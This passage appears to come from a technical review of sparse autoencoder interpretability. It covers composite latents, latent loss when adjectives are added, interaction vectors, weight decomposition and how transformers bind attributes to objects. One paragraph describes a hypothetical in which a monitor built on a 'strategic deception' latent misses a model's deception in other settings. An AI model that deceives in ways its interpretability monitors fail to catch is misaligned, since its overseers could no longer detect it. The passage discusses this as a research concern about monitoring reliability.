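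If composites displaced general latents, the best single latent for a general concept should become a worse detector as dictionaries get wider. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight datasets covering concepts such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. They trained a simple classifier on one latent at a time from each GPT-2 dictionary. Accuracy did not fall consistently with width, and the pattern varied by dataset. So for at least some general concepts, a wide dictionary still has a latent that works about as well as the best one in a narrow dictionary, even if many of its other latents break down into parts.

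## Does adding an adjective simply add latents?

If a dictionary has separate latents for an object and its properties, "yellow shovel" should activate all the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". SAEs mostly behaved this way in the toy models of Bolik and colleagues, but in the same paper's tests on real language models, a single adjective can switch off half of a noun's latents.

### The lost-latent rate

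Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding one adjective at a time, up to five. The adjectives mostly describe properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the frame "This is a …" and count only the latents that are active on the noun's tokens. The network processes text from left to right, so its activations at the noun can carry information about the adjectives before it.

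The main results come from Gemma 3 270M and an SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which roughly 60 to 150 are active per token. An appendix reports the same experiment on larger Gemma 3 models (up to 27 billion parameters), GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Let $S_0$ be the set of latents active for the bare noun and $S_k$ the set active for the same noun after $k$ adjectives. The lost-latent rate is the fraction of the first set that is missing from the second:

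$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

Suppose "shovel" activates ten latents, and "yellow shovel" activates seven of those plus five new ones. Three of the original ten are no longer active, so the rate of loss is 30%.

The five new latents don't affect the lost-latent rate, so it tests only half of the original idea, that the existing latents stay active. If adding "yellow" changed no latents, the rate would be zero, the best possible score. The rate also doesn't measure how strongly latents fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes latents in a toy transformer whose activation strength indicates the order of two inputs. The rate would miss a change in strength like that, but it counts losing a barely active latent as much as losing a strongly active one.

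### How many latents disappear

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It was lowest in early layers and rose with depth, levelling off at around 50% for one adjective in most models. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points, with most of the increase coming early.

Bolik and colleagues also compared each phrase with the next longer one. The largest loss of latents usually came with the first adjective. They suggest that the first adjective turns an isolated noun into a description, which later ones only extend. A simpler possibility is that the first adjective changes the kind of word just before the noun. "Shovel" follows "a" in the bare phrase and an adjective in all the others, so a latent for nouns directly after an article would stop activating when the first adjective is added and stay inactive as more are added.

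Almost any explanation would lead us to expect the rise with depth. In the earliest layers, the activation at the noun depends mostly on the noun itself, because the adjective can change it only after attention, which moves information between tokens, has brought information about the adjective to the noun.

### The same loss without an adjective

Attributing the loss to combining "yellow" with "shovel" requires knowing how many latents change when the context changes in some other way. Mei and Ma (2026) ran something close to this control in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They altered 1,000 prompts without changing a target phrase, then compared the latents active on the phrase's last token before and after. Their figures are averages over 27 SAEs on eight language models, including Gemma 3 270M, and their measure of loss is the same as the lost-latent rate.

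| Change to the prompt | Latents lost |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence in front | 47% |
| A distracting instruction in front | 49% |
| A request to restate or answer the prompt | 45% |
| A format wrapper, such as the label "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% |
| Replacement of a minor word, such as one name by another | 13% |

An unrelated sentence about an office window removes about as many latents as an adjective does in the deeper layers of Bolik and colleagues' models. A similar number of new latents replaced them, making up 46% of those active after the sentence. A large turnover can therefore occur without the network or the dictionary combining a property with an object.

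Neither half of the table matches the adjective experiment exactly. A whole sentence is a bigger addition than one word, and the small edits may not be next to the target phrase, whereas an adjective is next to its noun. The small edits suggest that some of the loss in Bolik and colleagues' experiment is specific to the adjective, but an exact control would insert a different kind of word in the same place.

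Mei and Ma also traced part of the effect to the network. Blocking attention to the added text in Pythia-70M, a small language model, reduced the changes in the most responsive latents to 5.5% of their original size for irrelevant sentences and 9.6% for distracting instructions. Most of the change therefore came from information that the network had moved to the target phrase. Pythia reacted unusually strongly to added sentences, though, so the figures may be less extreme in other models.

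### Latents that were active in earlier layers

Bolik and colleagues then asked whether the lost latents had been active at earlier layers when the network processed the longer phrase. At each earlier layer, they applied the SAE for the layer where a latent was missing to the residual stream, which all the layers share.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. In the other Gemma models and GPT-2, this share generally peaked between 50% and 80%, also in the middle layers. It stayed near 40% across Llama's layers and was around 80% in Mistral, where only a few layers had SAEs.

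Bolik and colleagues conclude that the network still uses many of the latents that seem to be lost, and that an SAE misses them because it is applied at only one point in the computation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because latents from an SAE trained on one layer may fire for different reasons on another, and searching more layers gives each latent more chances to fire. Knowing how often randomly chosen latents pass the same test would help.

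The result is also consistent with composites replacing simpler latents. A "shovel" latent could fire in early layers, and a composite could replace it once information about the colour arrives. The result is equally consistent with a change in the network's own representation, since later layers could overwrite what earlier ones wrote.

### Near zero or strongly negative?

A latent's *pre-activation* is the value the encoder computes before the nonlinearity determines whether the latent fires. Bolik and colleagues used it to distinguish two kinds of loss. A strongly negative value suggests that something in the activation opposes the latent, while a value near zero suggests that the latent's direction is absent or weak. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" means no further from zero than the latent's learned threshold. For the other SAEs, they used a cutoff of 0.1.

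In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that these latents had faded rather than been suppressed.

However, composites would also produce values near zero. In the three-latent encoder described earlier, a blue square gives the separate "blue" latent an input of exactly zero, because the two features cancel. Full absorption also gives an input of zero. Sparsity rewards an encoder for switching the separate latent off, but nothing rewards it for pushing the latent far below zero.

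The near-zero category also includes latents that just missed their threshold. A latent whose pre-activation falls from 1.1 times its threshold to 0.9 times counts the same as one that falls from five times its threshold to zero. The smaller drop may reflect a tiny disturbance, while the larger one is a real change in what the dictionary represents. Comparing each latent's pre-activation with and without the adjective would distinguish these cases.

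Results from the other models depend partly on the type of SAE. In Mistral, nearly all the previously active lost latents had negative pre-activations. But Mistral's SAEs use an ordinary ReLU, so an inactive latent can't have a positive pre-activation, and a cutoff of 0.1 may be tiny on those SAEs' scale. In GPT-2, neither category accounted for many of the lost latents. One likely reason is that GPT-2's SAEs are TopK, so a latent can have a clearly positive pre-activation and still be inactive because other latents had higher ones.

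### Fixed-size codes and narrow margins

A TopK SAE can't pass the union test, as Bolik and colleagues acknowledge. If exactly 32 latents must be active on every token and "yellow" adds four, then four of the latents for "shovel" must drop out, a loss of 12.5%. Losing half of them would take 16 new latents. The other types of SAE in the study have no such per-token limit, yet their losses are similar, so a fixed-size code can't be the general explanation.

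A TopK SAE limits how many latents can be active at once, so a latent can turn off even when a text's meaning is unchanged. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared texts with paraphrases, which should preserve every concept. Among active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. One latent ranked 128th, the last place that could be active, fell to 155th after a rewording that kept the sentence's content.

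Huang and colleagues also varied $k$ and the width separately. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare latent survived a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%, while changing the width made almost no difference. A larger $k$ leaves more room for new latents, but it also admits more weak ones that are easily displaced. Their figures come from activations averaged over a whole text, so they don't translate directly into loss rates for a single noun.

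JumpReLU latents don't compete for places, but they can also be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a given latent. In a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 latents with a clear interpretation fired on at most half of their new texts. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

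Only 6% of these latents were that unreliable, far too few to explain a loss of half the active set. But Tian and colleagues mostly started from texts on which a latent fired very strongly, whereas Bolik and colleagues counted every active latent, including weakly active ones, which are probably much easier to lose.

### Could composites replace the noun's latents?

Leask and colleagues found that some latents in large dictionaries look like compositions of latents in smaller ones, so a composite could plausibly replace a "shovel" latent. A composite for exactly "yellow shovel" is unlikely, since few texts mention yellow shovels and composites of rare pairs save little. Latents for broader combinations, such as "noun after a colour word", are more plausible because these are common.

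Bolik and colleagues doubt that the related phenomenon of absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and yet show much the same trends as the other SAEs. This comparison is weak because the other SAEs belong to different language models and differ in type and width. Matryoshka training also doesn't remove all absorption.

Knowing which latents disappear doesn't help much either. Bolik and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe latents and then predict from the descriptions where each would fire. The predictions were slightly less accurate for lost latents than for surviving ones, but the difference was often within the error bars. Bolik and colleagues suggest that lost latents may depend more on context or take part in more distributed computations, which would make them harder to describe. It is hard to tell from these scores whether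 the lost latents stood for the object, its grammatical role or the words around it.

Any composites would be among the *new* latents, which the lost-latent rate doesn't measure. If a composite had replaced "shovel", one of the new latents should have a decoder direction close to the sum of the lost latent's direction and one for the adjective. A change in the network's own representation need not produce such a latent, so looking for one would be a fairly direct test of whether composites explain the losses.

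### Interference and changes in the network

The adjective may instead leave the noun's features alone but add directions that overlap with them, incidentally lowering some pre-activations. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding randomly chosen decoder directions to the activation for a bare noun. In the Gemma models, directions with positive weights caused losses as large as those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers. But the simulated loss didn't rise with depth as the real one did, so Bolik and colleagues think interference contributes without being the main cause. The simulated disturbance also had the same norm as the original activation, so even where the losses match, the simulation doesn't show that one adjective would cause that much interference.

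The paper's first experiment gives some reason to think that a large change in the latent set often reflects a real change in the network's activation. It measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between their latent sets, and this overlap correlated with the similarity of the raw activations in the same layer. The experiment also compared both measures with human judgements. In Gemma 3 270M, latent overlap recovered categories such as "bird" slightly less well than the raw activations did, with a best score of 0.42 against 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither measure matched human judgements of which members are typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

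Some evidence also suggests that networks combine adjectives and nouns almost by addition. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal et al., 2025) studied models that turn a whole phrase into one vector. In Google's and Mistral's models, the vector for "red ball" was almost as similar to the sum of "red" and "ball" as to the vector for "red-colored ball". If activations at the noun were equally additive, much of the loss would come from the dictionary. But a vector for a whole phrase has to represent both words, whereas a language model can leave "yellow" at its own token and look it up when needed. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the activation at "shovel" is close to a sum in the language model itself.

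## Is the combination in the model or only in the dictionary?

Three kinds of network could give an SAE a "blue square" latent. In a *parts-only* network, the activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, and the SAE has fused the two. In a *pairs-only* network, an earlier layer has computed a separate direction for each coloured shape, so the latent is correct. A *mixed* network has directions for colours, shapes and their combination, so a dictionary needs all of them. The decoder direction doesn't show which kind of network the SAE was trained on. Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to find that many latents share parts, but latents in a mixed network would share parts too.

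### What a probe can and can't tell

Olah pointed out that a linear probe can read "red" from a code with one unit per colour-shape pair. A probe can also detect a combination in a parts-only code. Adding the strengths of "blue" and "square" gives 2 for a blue square, 1 for a blue circle or a red square, and 0 for a red circle. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe detects blue squares perfectly, although the network has no feature for them. Probes for "blue", "square" and "blue square" therefore succeed in all three kinds of network.

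A more informative target is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two properties, which is true when exactly one of them holds. For "blue" and "circular", it is true of blue squares and red circles. In a parts-only code, no linear probe can separate these from blue circles and red squares, just as no weighted sum could pick out Olah's black circles and white triangles. In a pairs-only code, a probe can do so by adding the blue-square and red-circle units. Success on the XOR shows that the activations are not a simple sum of parts, but it doesn't show that the network uses the combination.

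### The interaction vector

One can measure the departure from a simple sum directly. Average the activations for each of the four objects, and compute

$$I = \mu_{\text{blue square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}} - \mu_{\text{red square}} + \mu_{\text{red circle}}$$

The first two terms give the effect of turning a blue circle into a blue square, and the other two subtract the effect of the same change in red objects. If changing the shape has the same effect for both colours, $I$ is zero. For comparison, the colour effect is the sum of the two blue averages minus the sum of the two red ones. With perpendicular directions of length one, the lengths are as follows.

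| Network | Activation for a blue square | Colour effect | Interaction vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts only | $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$ | 2.83 | 0 |
| Pairs only | $e_{\text{blue square}}$ | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} + e_{\text{blue square}}$ | 3.46 | 2 |

Researchers can't tell a pairs-only code from a mixed one by looking at the vector alone. Each of the four pair directions equals a constant vector plus or minus a quarter each of the colour effect, the shape effect and $I$, so they can always redescribe a pairs-only code as a mixed one. To distinguish the two, they would have to find out whether later layers use colour separately from shape.

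Noise can also make an additive code look like a pairs-only one. Suppose activations typically lie 10 units from their average, and each average uses 100 examples. Each average is then off by about 1, and the four errors together give $I$ a length of about 2 even if its true length is zero. Computing $I$ separately from two halves of the data and taking the dot product of the two estimates avoids this, because their errors are unrelated.

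Rescaling also causes false alarms, since language models normalise activations before most layers use them. If "blue" has length 2 and the other directions have length 1, scaling every activation to length 1 shrinks blue objects more than red ones. Changing the shape then moves a blue object less than a red one, so $I$ has a length of 0.37 even though no direction represents the pair. This $I$ points along the difference between "square" and "circle", so researchers can remove the components of $I$ along the colour and shape effects and check how much remains.

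### Removing the interaction

If $I$ is real, one can test whether later layers respond to it by subtracting a quarter of $I$ from the activations for blue squares and red circles, adding a quarter to those for the other two objects, and letting the network continue. This makes the four averages exactly additive and leaves the colour and shape effects unchanged. If the output changes more than after a random change of the same size, the network depends on the combination. Adding more of $I$ should have the opposite effect.

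Switching the composite latent on or off is a worse test because it changes both "blue" and "square", so even a network that represents the two only separately would respond.

Removing $I$ may have no effect even if the model uses the combination, because a later neuron can compute it from additive activations. For example, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{blue}} + x_{\text{square}} - 1)$ fires only for blue squares. The interaction vector is zero at the neuron's input, but the neuron's output alone gives it a length of 1 one step later. A "blue square" latent trained on the earlier activations would fuse two parts that the network combines only at the next step, so whether the combination is in the model or only in the dictionary can differ between neighbouring layers.

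Removing $I$ may also fail to disrupt a neuron that reads a genuine pair direction. In the pairs-only code, removing $I$ lowers the "blue square" unit's value from 1 to 0.75 for blue squares and changes it to 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 for the other objects, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 still picks out blue squares. The test is more sensitive when the behaviour groups blue squares with red circles, because no threshold on an additive code can produce that grouping.

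In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) ran a related experiment on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, crossing formal and informal text with emotional and neutral text. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents and then a second model that predicted the SAE's reconstruction errors from its latents, using both weighted sums and products of pairs. The second model reduced the error by 23%, and products accounted for only 4.5% of that improvement. This suggests that interactions are small, but the result excludes any interaction that the SAE had already captured with a composite latent, because the second model predicted only the SAE's errors.

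Claflin also found a unit in the second model that responded differently to the four kinds of text, and fixed it at various strengths. The effect on the scores of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words was not additive ($p = 0.027$). This is weak evidence that the network combines features, because the interaction was between categories of *output* words. A single direction can favour words like "totally" that are both casual and emotional without any later layer combining two features.

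### Combinations as a by-product

There are good reasons to expect non-zero interaction vectors. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network could compute the AND of every pair of its features, where an AND is true only if both features are present. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

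They proved that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are active at a time. In their construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Many neurons receive both "blue" and "square", and the average of their outputs gives a good estimate of whether both are present. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but averaging reduces the resulting error. With one input per feature, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. It grows faster if the inputs are in superposition, but still much more slowly than the number of pairs.

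Even an untrained network can do this. Hänni and colleagues also proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND with a small error. For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on "blue" and −1 on "square", with no bias and nothing else active. It outputs 1 for blue alone and 0 for square alone, both, or neither, so its interaction is $0 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -1$. With random weights, about half of all neurons have weights of opposite sign for any given pair of features, and each of these neurons contributes to the interaction vector.

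Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network may represent many combinations it never uses, and that some SAE latents may correspond to these unused combinations. Their proofs cover only features that are either present or absent, and hold for very large networks, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a particular language model.

They suggest that this could explain why linear probes can detect XORs of seemingly arbitrary concepts in language models. In LLaMA-2-13B, for example, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination. However, random computation can't be the whole explanation. When the model's weights were shuffled, probes could still detect each property separately, but did no better on the XOR than the 75% that a probe for "either or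 both" would get. Training therefore makes such combinations easier to detect, perhaps because the network computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with them.

### Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan

For some tasks, a network has to combine features. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They isolated five of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. When given the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, these layers identified the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy.

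A weighted sum of the first and last names can't always recall the right facts for the right people, for the same reason it can't compute an XOR. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both score above the threshold for basketball, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan must too. The network therefore needs a non-linear step that treats the name as a whole.

The DeepMind researchers tested this with what is in effect the interaction vector $I$. They took the midpoint of the activations for two known athletes and the midpoint after swapping their surnames. The distance between these midpoints is half the length of $I$. They divided it by the distance from the athletes' midpoint to the midpoint for two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the activations are additive, and a ratio near 1 means that sharing names with the athletes makes no difference.

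| Activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the MLP layers | 60–70% |
| Outputs after a shuffle of the weights | 20–40% |
| Residual stream after the first of the five layers | about 30% |
| Residual stream after the last | about 50% |

The shuffled layers confirm that some interaction occurs without training, but training at least roughly doubles it in most layers. The interaction also builds up with depth in the residual stream, so one layer can be mostly additive while a later one is not. But the result was much the same when the researchers started from names the model didn't know, so these layers seem to combine any first name with any surname, whether or not the model has anything to recall.

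It is less clear that each person gets a single unit. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact. If the network first computed a "Michael Jordan" feature and then read every fact from it, one would expect more overlap. The clearest unit found was a neuron that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The network therefore uses the result of combining the names, but this neuron represents the sport rather than the person.

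The DeepMind researchers also apply their finding to latents such as "the" in mathematical text, which Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. If a network represents both "the" and "mathematical text", an MLP layer will probably represent their intersection even if nothing uses it. In that case the combination is in the model's activations, but the SAE latent for it is still not a unit of the network's computation.

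### Features of the activations or of the model?

SAEs can also find structure that comes from the data. The LessWrong essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which give a short description of the activations at one layer, from features of the model. The latter give the simplest account of how the whole network computes, with as few connections as possible between earlier and later features.

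Blue and red squares and circles illustrate the difference. Suppose one later unit depends on the colour and another on the shape. Four separate features need four connections to these units, one per feature, while four composite latents need eight, since each has both a colour and a shape. If there are four later units, one for each coloured shape, the composites need four connections and the separate features need eight. The activations could be identical in both networks. An SAE trained on them would then be identical too, so it must misdescribe at least one of the networks.

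This argument doesn't depend on SAEs tending to learn composites. The essay does predict that an SAE with four latents will learn the four combinations, which give the sparser code in its example. But in a reply to a comment, its writers accept that SAEs sometimes learn the parts instead, for example when several features are active in each of two groups. Three colours and three shapes make nine pairs but only six separate features. (A composite dictionary could rebuild the sum with just three latents by matching each colour with one shape, but it would be hard to select the matching with a one-layer encoder.) The writers add that the network may still use the combinations even if the parts give the sparser code.

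In the post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Heimersheim imagines a language model trained on text without Wikipedia. An SAE trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia pages might learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although learning such a feature would not have helped the model during training. He also imagines an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games. The SAE finds a "strategic deception" latent, while the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone monitoring that latent could miss deception in other settings.

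Heimersheim suggests mixing five real latents with five made-up ones that have similar properties, then trying to tell them apart using the model's weights and its responses to single prompts, but not the dataset. The same test could be run on composites by comparing a "blue square" latent with the sum of two features that never occur together. If the network responds to both directions in the same way, the combination probably comes from the data.

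A commenter on the Apollo essay argued that an SAE may still be useful if it breaks concepts down differently from the network, since one may be able to work out the network's own units from its later computation. The essay's writers replied that the same defence would apply to single neurons, which also contain all the information needed to recover the features. They think working out the right units from the later computation is the whole job. The commenter called the question moot because a network doesn't use human concepts, and added that the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together should give the effect of "red". That works as long as those are the only red things, but it doesn't cover a red triangle, for which the dictionary has no latent.

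Looking at more than one layer doesn't necessarily help. A transcoder, for example, uses sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input. The essay's writers agree with another commenter that a standard transcoder could still learn combinations where the network uses their parts. Its training also rewards sparsity, and predicting one layer's output doesn't determine how later layers use it.

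### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Some researchers have started to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations, because the weights determine what the network can do with those activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction from the activations and writes another. A second network estimates which components matter for each token. The output should stay the same whether the other components are on, off or partly on, in any combination. Training enforces this partly by using combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

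This requirement should discourage false composites. Suppose a matrix handles "blue" and "square" separately, but a decomposition has one component for blue squares and another for blue circles. The "blue circle" component is supposed to be irrelevant to a blue square, but it responds to blue, so if left on it still activates at half strength and adds too much blue and some circle to the output. A separate "circle" component would not activate on a blue square, so leaving it on would not change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar argument about features that split into many narrow ones.

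The method could also detect combinations that the interaction vector misses. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_{\text{blue}} + x_{\text{square}} - 1)$ takes additive activations as input, but its input weights form a single component that responds to "blue" and "square" together. Removing that component changes the output only for blue squares. The decomposition should therefore treat the pair as one unit, even though the activations represent "blue" and "square" only as separate features.

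Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, with an average of 205 active per token. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in the main run, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Spare components could easily be used for composites, so the flat count is encouraging, although the experiment was about splitting and didn't test known combinations.

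In one of their examples, one component of an attention layer responds to the word "it" and another responds to verbs such as "is". The attention score multiplies what the two components read, so together they detect "it" followed by such a verb. The network computes this combination, but the simplest description has two components and an interaction instead of a single "it is" unit.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the important components switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. Its output was fairly robust when a search for harmful combinations of the remaining components ran for 20 steps, but not when it ran for 160. Some components also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

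The rule for when a component counts as active can also encode a combination. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a component by the directions it reads and writes and by this rule, which can depend on the context. A component that reads only "blue" might therefore be active only for squares.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, had already recovered known mechanisms in toy models with an earlier version of the method. Scaling it up is harder, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, demonstrations of weight decomposition reach about 100 million parameters. The Gemma 2 models, which have large public collections of SAEs, are 10 to 1,000 times larger, so researchers can't yet use weight decomposition to check the composite latents in those SAEs.

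## How do networks record which attribute belongs to which object?

When an input contains several objects, a network has to represent which features belong together as well as which are present. Researchers call this the binding problem. Suppose a single vector represents a scene as the sum of its features. The vector for "blue square and red circle" is then

$$d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}} + d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}$$

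If a network represents a scene only by adding one vector for each feature, "red circle and blue square" and "red square and blue circle" get the same vector because they have the same four features. No later layer can then tell the two scenes apart.

A unit for each pair solves this problem, because the first scene activates "blue square" and "red circle" while the second activates "red square" and "blue circle". Some composite latents may therefore reflect a job the network has to do. In one case, pair directions are unavoidable. If a scene's vector is the sum of one vector $\mu$ per object, the difference between the two scenes is

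$$\mu_{\text{blue square}} + \mu_{\text{red circle}} - \mu_{\text{red square}} - \mu_{\text{blue circle}}$$

This is the interaction vector from the previous section, so the difference is zero if colours and shapes simply add. But networks have other ways to distinguish objects, and these would appear differently in a dictionary.

### Additive binding

Wattenberg and Viégas survey the mechanisms that researchers have proposed. In additive binding, the network multiplies each of two vectors by its own fixed matrix before adding them:

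$$r = Ax + By$$

For the two coloured shapes, $x$ could be $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$ and $y$ could be $d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}$. Swapping the colours now changes $r$, because $A\,d_{\text{blue}}$ and $B\,d_{\text{blue}}$ are different vectors. The matrices act as two slots. If they are random rotations, the directions in one slot are nearly perpendicular to those in the other, so a later layer can read either slot. Attention layers do something similar, since they multiply information by a matrix when they copy it from one token to another.

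A dictionary trained on $r$ would have one latent for "blue in the first slot" and another for "blue in the second slot". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates *echo features*. With 1,000 features, two slots give 2,000 latents and three slots give 3,000. A network could also store a tree by applying the matrices repeatedly, in which case the four grandchildren of a node would need 4,000 latents.

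Each echo represents a single feature in a single place, so it is not a composite. In the survey's simplified model, each of the 1,000 features appears in a given slot in one input out of 1,000. A particular pair of features across the two slots appears in one input out of a million, so an SAE gains almost nothing by merging the pair. Features that often share a slot could still merge, as in any additive code.

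Echoes should also be recognisable. If a single matrix maps the directions of many latents onto those of many others, the second group probably consists of echoes of the first.

### Outer products

Another proposal multiplies the two vectors. The outer product $xy^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $x_i y_j$. The scene with the blue square becomes

$$d_{\text{blue}}\, d_{\text{square}}^\top + d_{\text{red}}\, d_{\text{circle}}^\top$$

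To find the colour of the square, a later layer multiplies this table by $d_{\text{square}}$. If the shape directions are perpendicular and have length one, the second term vanishes and $d_{\text{blue}}$ remains. But for vectors of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, the table has 589,824 entries, so practical versions compress it back to the original length, which introduces some error.

Each pair of features contributes its own direction to the result, so 1,000 features give up to 1,000,000 pair directions. If each feature appears independently on each side in one of every 1,000 inputs, a given pair occurs about 15 times in 15 million activations. An SAE trained on those activations would probably learn latents for much more common pairs and miss most of the others. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information in a network that standard methods fail to find.

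The pair latents that the SAE did learn would be correct, but they would not be composites in the geometric sense. The dot product of the tables for "blue square" and "blue circle" is

$$(d_{\text{blue}} \cdot d_{\text{blue}})(d_{\text{square}} \cdot d_{\text{circle}})$$

which is zero if the two shapes are perpendicular. The two pairs then have no "blue" part in common, and a meta-SAE would find nothing to extract. Leask and colleagues found that many GPT-2 latents do share parts, which counts against pure product binding as the source of those latents. It doesn't rule out products altogether. If all shape vectors have a component in common, every blue object's table includes the same "blue" part as well as a part for the pair.

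### Identity vectors

A transformer doesn't have to put both objects into one vector, since it has a separate activation for each token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that language models add a tag to each token, with matching tags for things that belong together. The activation for the $k$-th entity $e$ and that for its attribute $a$ are

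$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags. In a text about a blue square and a red circle, "blue" and "square" have the first pair of tags and "red" and "circle" have the second. To answer a question about the square's colour, the model looks for the colour whose tag matches. No single activation has to represent "blue square".

Tags only need to differ from one another within a text. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that the tags could be effectively random from one text to the next. A dictionary would then find 1,000 latents for 1,000 features, but no interpretable latent for the binding. If the model instead reuses the same tags in the same order, a dictionary could also learn latents such as "belongs to the second pair". Ten positions would add 10 latents, or 20 if entities and attributes have different tags.

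### Binding by strength

*Order by Scale*, a workshop paper on a small attention-only transformer, reports a mechanism outside these three groups. The model records the order of two inputs in the relative sizes of their vectors, so that $2x + y$ could mean "$x$ then $y$" and $x + 2y$ the reverse. This requires no additional latents, so a dictionary for 1,000 features still needs only 1,000 latents.

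The network then records the order in how strongly the latents fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, one latent's strength correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Scaling that latent made the model swap its outputs in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active.

### A toy model that looks up facts

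*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares SAEs with a binding mechanism that the researchers had worked out by other means. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the project, gives the details. The model is a transformer with two attention layers, two heads per layer and no MLP layers. (Each attention head moves its own selection of information between tokens.)

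Each prompt lists five to eight made-up facts, each written as an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma, as in "Alice lives-in Paris,". The prompt ends with a query such as "lives-in Alice ?", and the model has to answer "Paris". The query puts the relation before the entity so that the model can't just continue a sequence it has already seen. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test prompt correctly.

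In the first layer, one head gathers each fact's entity and relation, which together form its address, at the comma after the fact. The other head gathers the answer, or payload, at the same comma. Linear probes could read the address from the first head and the payload from the second with 100% accuracy.

The address could have been a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for every entity and relation. To test this, the team averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs and compared them with a sum:

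$$\text{address}(E, R) \approx \mu + u_E + v_R$$

Here $\mu$ is a mean shared by all addresses, $u_E$ depends only on the entity, and $v_R$ depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so any interaction accounts for at most 0.2%.

A sum is enough for retrieval because the second layer compares addresses by taking the dot product of the query's address with the address at each comma. If we ignore the shared mean and treat all the entity and relation parts as perpendicular vectors of length one, then for the query "lives-in Alice", a fact that matches on both counts scores 2, while a fact about Alice's job or about where Bob lives scores 1. Attention gives the most weight to the highest score, so the model finds the right fact without a unit for "Alice lives in". In the trained model, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt, by an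 average margin of about 103.

The team also changed the addresses directly. When they copied the correct fact's address to the comma of a wrong fact, the model no longer clearly favoured either answer. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the wrong fact's answer. The right answer's score went from 24.5 above the wrong answer's to 24.5 below it.

### What the SAEs recovered

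The team trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight active at a time, on the address head's output and on the residual stream after the first layer. The reconstructions captured 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively, and the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on them.

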